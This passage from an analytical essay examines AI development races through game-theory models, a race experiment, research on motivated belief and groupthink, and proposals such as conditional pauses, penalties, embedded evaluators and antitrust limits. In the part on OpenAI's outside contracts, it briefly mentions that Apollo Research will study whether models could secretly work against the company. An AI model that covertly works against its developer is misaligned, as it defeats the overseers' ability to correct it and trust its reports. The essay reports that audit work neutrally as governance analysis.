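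Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But its AI is also riskier in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, the risk is 70 percent.

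More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the formulas give a risk of 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 52 percent if each also knows its rival's. Teams that know each other's capabilities know how close the race is. A leader with a large advantage can be careful, while one just ahead of its rival cuts its precautions almost to nothing. But knowing the rival's capability can also lower the risk. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability, 67 percent when each also knows its rival's, and 50 percent when neither team knows any capability, even its own.

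This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a team with a small lead may still lose. They find that public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost settles the race. Rivals that discover a large gap compete less, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting by rivals that discover they are close. If a release rule makes a developer publish its test results, rivals also learn how close they are, and whether that adds to the danger depends on how much a small lead affects who wins.

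Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that binds itself, but the effect can be calculated from their formulas. Suppose one team is bound to complete safety in the two-team race where nobody knows anyone's capability, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5. The free team's best reply is to raise its own safety level from 0.75 to about 0.90. It now wins more often at any given safety level, so each cut in safety puts more of its wins at risk. The chance of disaster falls from 25 percent to about 5 percent. The bound team wins less often, but its average payoff still rises from 0.375 to about 0.44 because it never causes a disaster when it wins.

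The bound team does worse if cutting corners matters much more than skill. With μ = 0.2, the free team gives up about 15 percent of its safety, which is enough to win 97 percent of the time. The bound team's payoff falls from 0.05 to less than 0.03, but the risk of disaster falls from 90 percent to about 15 percent. A rule can thus make the race much safer while leaving the developer that adopts it worse off, so a developer that cares only about winning would not adopt it.

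Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model how much faster a developer can go by ignoring safety. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s but has probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well. If the prize is large and close, earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers then share the prize and get ½ each. Two unsafe developers also share it but reach it sooner, so each gets ½ × s(1 − p) over the same period. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, for a payoff of s(1 − p), and leaves the safe one with almost nothing.

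Two developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behavior spreads only if it is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers end up unsafe although all would do better if all were safe. Safe behavior spreads without help above 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers as a group do better by being unsafe, so Han and colleagues think regulation there could do more harm than good.

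The dilemma zone contains two of the games described earlier. A developer does best to be safe against a safe rival if ½ is more than s(1 − p), which at this speed means a risk above 67 percent. Between 33 and 67 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that binds itself loses the prize. Between 67 and 78 percent, they are in an assurance game, and one developer's credible rule could lead its rival to be safe too.

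These thresholds are far above the 2 percent of the Thursday launch because they count only the loss of a developer's own winnings. Han and colleagues report similar results when a setback also hits other developers in the race, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. A catastrophe that harmed millions of outsiders would justify caution at a much lower probability, but developers that ignored those outsiders would still race.

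Who adopts the rule may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game but varies who competes with whom. The results barely change when every developer has the same number of rivals, but unsafe development becomes much less common when a few have far more rivals than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that changing the behavior of a few influential participants could shift the whole field. If so, a rule would achieve more at a leading company than at a minor one, though this assumes that developers copy whichever competitors do well.

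A rule may also lead a developer to invent better safeguards that its rivals then copy. This usually helps, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that rivals may respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. The paper models two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In one example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. If each state's most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both use it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent neither state uses its most powerful version even if they draw level. Reducing the danger of that version from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a large enough reduction would still make the race safer.

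Stafford and colleagues also find that, over a middle range of incentives, each state will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game. In their model, a leader's decision to wait can make the race safer or more dangerous, because it gives the rival time to catch up. A moderately hostile rival that is behind tends to wait and takes the risk only once it has drawn level, so letting it catch up is dangerous. A very hostile rival that is only a little behind will take the risk to close the gap, so letting it catch up makes the race safer.

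### An experiment in which players knew the risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half.

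Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gave an average of nine. The player ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the two split it if they tied.

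At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. The instructions explained the calculation, and the screen showed each player's current risk in every round.

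Readers can use the paper's formulas to calculate what players would earn on average if each made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and even two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form an assurance game, so a player who could credibly promise to stay Safe should expect a Safe reply. But that promise can fail if the rival can change its choice between rounds, because the winner takes the whole prize. A rival that chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a 90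 percent maximum, it would run a 10 percent risk and earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if it stayed Safe. A player bound to choose Safe every time would get less than 9. Fernández Domingos and Han find that at 90 percent the only stable strategy in their simplified model starts Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.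 That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

The paper's main findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. In the preregistered type of regression, however, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players who started with an Unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

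The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, and those further behind chose it more often. This association was statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated relationship was reversed, with players who were further ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often. This may be partly because frequent Unsafe choices put players ahead in the first place. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

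The design also limits what the experiment can show about AI developers. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much competition increased Unsafe play. A setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly harm people other than its developer. The races lasted minutes, and participants had only a few pounds and no reputation at stake.

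The experiment fits the race-incentives diagnosis in one respect, since many participants chose Unsafe even though the researchers had told them the risk, especially after their opponent had done so. But the researchers did not study what participants believed about the risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cuts average earnings from constant Unsafe play by three-quarters, yet participants chose Unsafe just as often. They may have cared more about winning than about the money, or paid little attention to the numbers. Some may also have seen a high risk and still felt that the setback would not happen to them.

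## Can race incentives themselves distort judgment?

The two versions of the Thursday launch may be connected, because the rival that tempts the leaders to release may also make them want a lower estimate of the risk. Waiting would lose them customers, and an estimate of half a percent lets them release without feeling reckless. In that case the race causes the misjudgment, and a full explanation has to include both.

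Economists call the lower estimate a motivated belief, meaning one that people hold partly because it is comfortable or profitable. The leaders believe what they say, so they are not lying, but their error differs from an ordinary mistake because it would shrink if they had less to gain from it.

### Workers who believe a dangerous job is safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (George Akerlof and William Dickens, 1982) gave an early economic account of such beliefs. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. According to a commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, the paper argues that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, then convince themselves that the jobs are safe, and so do not buy the available safety equipment.

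A worker who thinks his job is safe escapes the daily fear, and the belief harms him only if it leads him to a worse decision. At first there is no protective equipment to buy, so the belief does him little harm. When good equipment later goes on sale, he still thinks the job is safe and doesn't buy it. Akerlof and Dickens conclude that a law requiring the equipment can leave such workers better off.

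A developer in a race may be in a similar position. In the invented figures used earlier, releasing now is worth 100 with no rival, less than the expected harm of 200 at the calm estimate of 2 percent. A developer that wrongly puts the risk at half a percent therefore releases when it should wait. With a rival close behind, releasing is worth 300, which exceeds the expected harm at either estimate, so the developer releases in both cases. The comforting belief no longer changes the decision, so the developer loses nothing yet by holding it.

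Suppose that after the launch an engineer proposes a filter that would halve the risk, at a cost of 60 units. If the risk is 2 percent, the filter prevents 100 units of expected harm and is worth adding. But the leaders believe the risk is half a percent, so they expect the filter to prevent only 25 units and turn it down. They had a sound competitive reason to release, but the belief that made them comfortable releasing now leads them to reject a worthwhile safeguard.

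Such beliefs can also build up slowly. Yang (2025) cites Akerlof and Dickens for the idea that people who choose high-risk industries may gradually become desensitized to danger and care less about safety regulations. If leaders have been racing for two years, their estimate of the risk in January may already be too low, and a rule they write then will share the error.

Some evidence counts against a strong version of this theory. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers' perceptions of risk rose with the actual risk in their industry, and that workers who perceived risks earned higher wages for bearing them. So workers in dangerous jobs do not generally think their jobs are safe. They could still underestimate the danger, since a miner can know that mining is riskier than office work and put both risks too low.

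### How denial spreads

Akerlof and Dickens describe a worker who deceives only himself, but release decisions involve groups. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others. In his model, the members of a joint project receive the same news about its prospects. After bad news, each can accept it and stop contributing, or suppress it and carry on. Until the outcome arrives, their expectations bring them hope or dread. Denial gives them more hope during that time but risks a serious mistake.

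Whether other people's denial makes you more likely to deny bad news depends on how their actions affect you. If their efforts still help you after bad news, as in Bénabou's examples of team sports and ordinary mortgage lending in a mild recession, their optimism improves your prospects and makes the truth easier to face. If their persistence harms you, as when colleagues at a failing bank keep buying toxic assets, their denial makes your situation worse and gives you more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

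The numbers in this example are invented. The chance of good news is 80 percent. If everyone carries on, each member gains 100 after good news and loses 100 after bad news. Each member's own action accounts for 40 percent of his gain or loss, and the others' actions account for 60 percent. The effort of carrying on lowers his payoff by 20, and hope or dread counts 55 percent as much as the outcome itself. His payoffs after bad news are as follows.

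| | He faces the news | He denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The others face it | 0 | −5 |
| The others deny it | −93 | −87 |

If the others face the news and he does too, everyone stops and nobody loses anything. If he alone denied it, he would spend 20, lose 40 through his own action and gain 55 from false hope, for a total of −5, so he does better to face it. If the others deny the news, he loses 60 whatever he does. A realist also dreads that loss in advance, which takes away another 33 and leaves him at −93. A denier spends 20, loses 100 (the same 60 plus 40 through his own action) and gains 33 from hope. He knows that he tends to suppress bad news, so he trusts his own optimism only up to the 80 percent he started with. His total is −87, slightly better than the realist's.

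The same people with the same news can therefore settle into realism or denial, and once in denial no member gains by leaving it alone. Bénabou's condition for both outcomes to be possible, given the right weight on hope and dread, is

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the project's value to each member after good and bad news if everyone carries on, and α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on his own action. The right side is the member's loss from the others' denial. The left side reflects the appeal of believing in good news, which would exist even if the others never changed their behavior. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 200 = 40 and the right side is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the condition holds. If each member's payoff depended only on his own action, the right side would be zero, and a member of this group would lose 65 by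 denying the news and nothing by facing it.

The model includes no rivals and no prize for finishing first. Applied to AI, it suggests that denial could spread between companies even without a race, because a catastrophe caused by one would harm the others. A developer that accepts the 2 percent estimate has to live with knowing that several competitors are releasing similar AI models and that it cannot stop them. The race gives it a further motive for denial, since a low estimate also excuses its own release.

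Inside a company, Bénabou expects beliefs to pass down from leaders to staff, because managers' decisions affect workers more than the reverse. He thinks collective denial is most likely in ventures that use new and complex technology, are generally profitable, and carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. Frontier developers fit much of this description, particularly where staff hold a lot of company stock. But people who can get out do not always do so. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company shares, and most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point.

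In the model, sufficiently bad news can bring a group back to reality, because mistakes become too damaging. But if members' fates are closely tied, or they began very optimistic, worse news can push a realistic group into denial. A more alarming test result might therefore make some release teams more careful and others less careful.

Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. His evidence about organizations came from case studies and official inquiries, which start from known disasters and so leave out groups that were just as optimistic and turned out to be right.

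### Experiments that changed what people wanted to believe

To test whether incentives change beliefs, researchers have to change what people want to be true without changing the evidence. Debating tournaments do this when they randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at two international tournaments, asking debaters about relevant facts and paying them for accuracy. The debaters' factual beliefs still shifted toward their assigned side, as did their attitudes and their confidence in that side's case. This shift happened before the debate started, and hearing the opposing arguments did not bring the two sides' beliefs back together.

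An employee who has to present the case for a launch is in much the same position as those debaters. She may begin with an open mind and become convinced while preparing her slides. This may happen because people find it easier to convince others when they are convinced themselves, as Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Mindful Economics*. A developer in a race has many people to convince, including investors, customers and its own board.

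*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) reports five experiments on dread with 1,714 participants. People had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it threatened them, especially when the patterns were more ambiguous. This effect disappeared when the patterns could bring monetary gains instead. Larger payments for accuracy reduced the error only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

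That last result matters most for release decisions. A bonus for accurate risk assessment might persuade a team to rerun a careless test or read the logs more closely, but it would help less when a result stays unclear after months of work, as in Anthropic's biology trial. A company would also struggle to award the bonus fairly. A catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening will usually not happen, so a team that estimated half a percent will look at least as accurate as one that estimated 2 percent.

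Earlier experiments also found that paying people for accuracy left some bias in place. In one by Mayraz, described by Bénabou, participants were assigned to be buyers or sellers at a future price and then asked to predict it. Their predictions varied with whether a higher or lower price would earn them more, even though Mayraz paid them for accuracy. In two other studies, people responded less to bad news than to good news about their own intelligence, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact rank. Neither the bias nor the avoidance appeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, which made the ranks uninformative about the person, so difficulty with probabilities alone is an unlikely explanation.

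These studies show that stakes can distort people's estimates, even when being wrong loses them money. None involved a release team, and none supports the fourfold error in the invented example. Participants also had far less experience with their tasks than safety researchers have with theirs. But expertise may offer less protection than it seems to. Bénabou and Tirole report that people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone to self-serving reasoning about neutral questions, but more prone to it about ideologically charged topics such as climate change. Skilled people are better at finding flaws in evidence, but they can apply that skill selectively.

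Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis involves stakes closer to those of a launch. Bénabou cites a study of mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, the business of turning home loans into tradable investments. They were more likely than real estate lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were spending their own money, so they probably didn't privately expect a crash. Another study found that banks' analysts understood fairly well how mortgage investments would perform if house prices fell, but gave that outcome a very low probability. They had a reasonable idea of H but badly underestimated p. However, neither group was randomly assigned to its job, so people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose the mortgage business.

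### Pressure on the threshold finding

The most direct testimony about pressure at an AI developer comes from Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains Anthropic's 2026 policy change. People generally understood the earlier policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross one within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

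Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could severely damage the company. Karnofsky also thought the declaration would do the public little visible good, since rivals would carry on and the evidence would not persuade governments. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call, but he wished the company were not in that situation. He adds that under the old policy, the company would constantly have had to argue one of those two points in its published risk reports. He expects honesty to be easier without such severe consequences.

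His testimony is better evidence that the pressure existed than that it was harmless. He advised on these decisions from inside the company, and admitting to the pressure does not flatter his employer. But his account also supports the change he was defending. And if the pressure did distort the assessments, the people who felt it would have trouble noticing, because motivated beliefs seem reasonable to the people who hold them.

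The mechanism he describes does not require anyone to be dishonest. A stricter consequence raises the price of an honest finding. Suppose assessors would count it as a loss of 100 units if they cleared a model that had in fact crossed the threshold, and the company loses C units whenever they declare a crossing. If they give full weight to the company's loss, they declare a crossing only when

x × 100 > C

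where x is the probability they privately give to its having happened. If the consequence is an extra safeguard that costs 20, they declare a crossing once x passes 20 percent. If it is a long pause that costs 80, they need more than 80 percent. At 70 percent they think the model has probably crossed, yet they find that it has not. Some assessors would do this knowingly. Others would go over the evidence again until 70 percent no longer seemed right.

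To compare the rules, suppose that for models that really have crossed, x is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100 percent. The extra safeguard prevents half of a model's harm, and the pause prevents all of it.

| Consequence of a finding | Who decides | Probability needed | Crossings declared | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguard, cost 20 | Company | 20% | 80% | 40% |
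| Long pause, cost 80 | Company | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Long pause while rivals also pause, cost 30 | Company | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Long pause, cost 80 | Outsider told to use a 20% standard | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The first two rows illustrate Karnofsky's argument. The pause is nominally twice as protective, but it prevents half as much harm because the company rarely triggers it. The last row shows why a critic could accept all his claims about the pressure and still reject his conclusion.

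One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that if the prospect of a pause created pressure to misrepresent the risk, this should "seriously call Anthropic's ability to self-govern into question". The commenter objected that Anthropic had responded by removing the pause requirement, which left it free to deploy very unsafe models, while the conflict between commercial success and safety would only grow. The commenter did not propose outside assessors, but the argument naturally leads to them. People who would not lose from a pause should assess the risk, and the pause requirement can stay. Version 3.0 goes a small way in that direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it requires independent review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar.

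Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. He wrote that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this does not show that a particular governance structure has failed. The distinction matters less for accuracy than for blame, since the debaters' beliefs in the tournament experiments also shifted without pressure from executives.

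### When one of several careful developers is wrong

A dangerous release can also look like degraded judgment when pressure has affected nobody. Suppose five developers each have a model of the same kind, which is in fact too dangerous to release. Each assesses its model carefully and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one releases is

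1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers it would be 65 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic person then decides for the group, so the group will act too often even if all its members are unbiased and want the best for everyone.

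The curse differs from both diagnoses because no developer in the example estimates the risk worse than it would have in a calm month, and none releases for fear of being overtaken. But the result can easily mislead an investigator. Suppose five honest teams put the risk of similar models at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 percent, and only the team with the lowest estimate releases. Someone who examines that company alone will find that its estimate was a quarter of the average and may blame launch pressure, even though the team might have given the same estimate in a calm month.

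A rule that makes each developer calmer would not remove the problem. Each of the five would have to cut its own error rate to about 2 percent to bring the overall chance of a mistaken release back to 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, take into account that the most optimistic person is probably mistaken, or defer to the group. If the five released only when a majority judged the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1 percent.

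These figures assume that errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of at least one release would stay at 10 percent, but all five would release together, and a majority vote would not prevent any of these releases.

The curse makes the other two problems worse. If competitive pressure doubled each developer's error rate to 20 percent, the chance of at least one mistaken release would rise from 41 to 67 percent. In an assurance game, where developers prefer to wait if the others do, a mistaken release by the most optimistic developer can start a race because it gives the rest a reason to follow, even if they still judge the risk correctly.

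### If the race lowers the estimate

If competition produces at least part of the misjudgment, easing competition may improve judgment as well as incentives. When rivals also pause, a company loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous, which is why the results in the third row of the table are so much better than those in the second. The improvement may be slow, because people who have come to believe that their work is safe do not change their minds as soon as a rival agrees to wait. It may also be incomplete, because Bénabou's model requires only a shared stake in the outcome. He cites the official inquiries into the *Challenger* and *Columbia* space shuttle disasters as striking records of groupthink at NASA, which was not racing a commercial rival to launch.

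Self-binding alone has a different problem. A rule for what happens after a model crosses a threshold does not protect the judgment of whether it has crossed, so the distortion may move to that judgment. Counting every ambiguous result as a crossing would remove one source of distortion, but the same pressure would then affect which tests assessors run and which results they call ambiguous. The pressure can also grow while the rule stays the same. A four-week wait matters little when the nearest rival is a year behind, but if the gap shrinks to a week, the wait threatens the developer's lead, and assessors have more reason to find that the model is below the threshold.

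This difficulty applies to rules under which a particular finding leads to a heavy loss. Bénabou's model supports another kind of self-binding, in which an organization protects dissenters before it knows what they will say. Once bad news arrives, every member may prefer to silence whoever reports it, yet all of them can have good reason beforehand to make that impossible. If a company guarantees its assessors' jobs and their access to the board, they have less to lose by reporting an honest finding, but the company still loses just as much if that finding stops a launch.

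## Which remedy fits which diagnosis, and what does a wrong diagnosis cost?

A company that protects its assessors still loses customers if it acts on their findings while a rival ships. Only a remedy that also affects the rival can change that.

### Holding only if the rival holds

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold a model for as long as a named rival does the same. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an unconditional promise fails because the rival gains by releasing alone. Under a conditional promise, the developer will release if the rival does. The rival then gets 6 if it holds and 2 if it releases, so it holds. A conditional promise fails against the determined rival, which gets 7 when both release and 6 when both hold.

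The rival also has to trust the promise, because a developer that broke it would get 8 instead of 6 and leave the rival with 0. If the developer keeps its word with probability h, holding is worth 6h to the rival and releasing is worth 2, so h must be above one-third. The developer also has to notice cheating. If it does so with probability d, cheating gives the rival an expected 2d + 8(1 − d), or 8 − 6d, which is less than 6 when d is above one-third. A public launch is impossible to hide, but a company can train a model or use it internally without outsiders knowing.

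Anthropic came close to making such a promise in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody has agreed on those terms, so a rival does not yet know what it would have to do to make Anthropic stop.

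A month later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and OpenAI helped shape the wording. The labs may face a prisoner's dilemma, as the headline says, but the signatories' claim fits all three games described earlier, because a developer that holds alone gets 0 in each. The games require different remedies. One credible promise is enough in the assurance game, while the prisoner's dilemma requires a conditional promise or an enforceable agreement. The determined rival holds only if something changes its payoffs.

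### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for releasing early changes the rival's payoffs. Each cell below gives the rival's payoff from holding, its payoff from releasing, and the penalty that would make it hold.

| What the developer does | Rival in the prisoner's dilemma | Determined rival |
|---|---|---|
| Releases whatever the rival does | 0 or 2: above 2 | 0 or 7: above 7 |
| Holds whatever the rival does | 6 or 8: above 2 | 6 or 8: above 2 |
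| Holds only if the rival holds | 6 or 2: none | 6 or 7: above 1 |

In the dilemma, if both developers face a penalty above 2 for releasing, each does better by holding, whatever the other does. The same penalty also deters the determined rival. The developer holds to avoid the penalty, so the rival gets 6 by holding and less than 6 by releasing. If the developer has also made a conditional commitment, a penalty above 1 is enough.

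These figures assume that the regulator penalizes every early release. If it catches only one in four, the fine in the dilemma has to be above 8. Someone other than the developer also has to make the finding that triggers the penalty. If a company assesses its own models, a fine for releasing one above the threshold gives it another reason to find them below it.

No company can fine its rival, so penalties usually have to come from a government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

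### Common thresholds and ways to check them

Developers that promise to hold releases under the same conditions need a common measure of what their models can do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested one on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before their models passed each in a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters reports that they call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ. It also reports that common standards are meant to spare careful developers a competitive disadvantage.

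Perplexity has weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. According to Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because OpenAI calculates them with internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without an enforcer, a common threshold could be enough in an assurance game, where each developer mainly needs to know what the other means by holding, but in the dilemma each would still gain 2 by breaking the agreement.

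*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes checking on developers through embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any agreement on pace. Anthropic committed on its own in September to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman soon pledged to match that commitment.

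OpenAI signed contracts with four outside groups on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed them but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, which is narrower than the survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

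None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. They have no access to the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo's terms are stronger in some respects. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

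Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider these conditions a retreat from the pledge. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint. OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase that meets its commitments under the White House accord, and it plans a longer engagement with Transluce in early 2027.

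Anthropic's evaluators have faced similar limits. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Diario TI article citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found the company's capability gains had nearly doubled in pace within a year, largely because it was using its own AI. The article says Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

Agreements of this kind probably help more with misjudgment than with races. An evaluator who spends four months with the logs may find a danger that the team has convinced itself isn't there. But a rival deciding whether to hold back a release needs to know whether OpenAI is holding back too, and none of the four contracts covers that.

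### Whether rivals may agree to wait

Competition law is a further obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, usually without hearing its justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Two companies fixing prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other while both prefer mutual restraint. Their restraint harms customers, so supporters of a pause have to show that a pause protects the public.

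A court might not accept safety as a defense. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic when the argument concerns AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

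In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, since there is no agreement. The risk is higher if each lab contracts separately with a common auditor, and highest if the labs make a formal pact. The features that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, mutual notification, verification and consequences for leaving, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

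A statute would largely remove this problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say in new guidelines when they would judge a joint pause fully on its merits. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

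### Escape clauses

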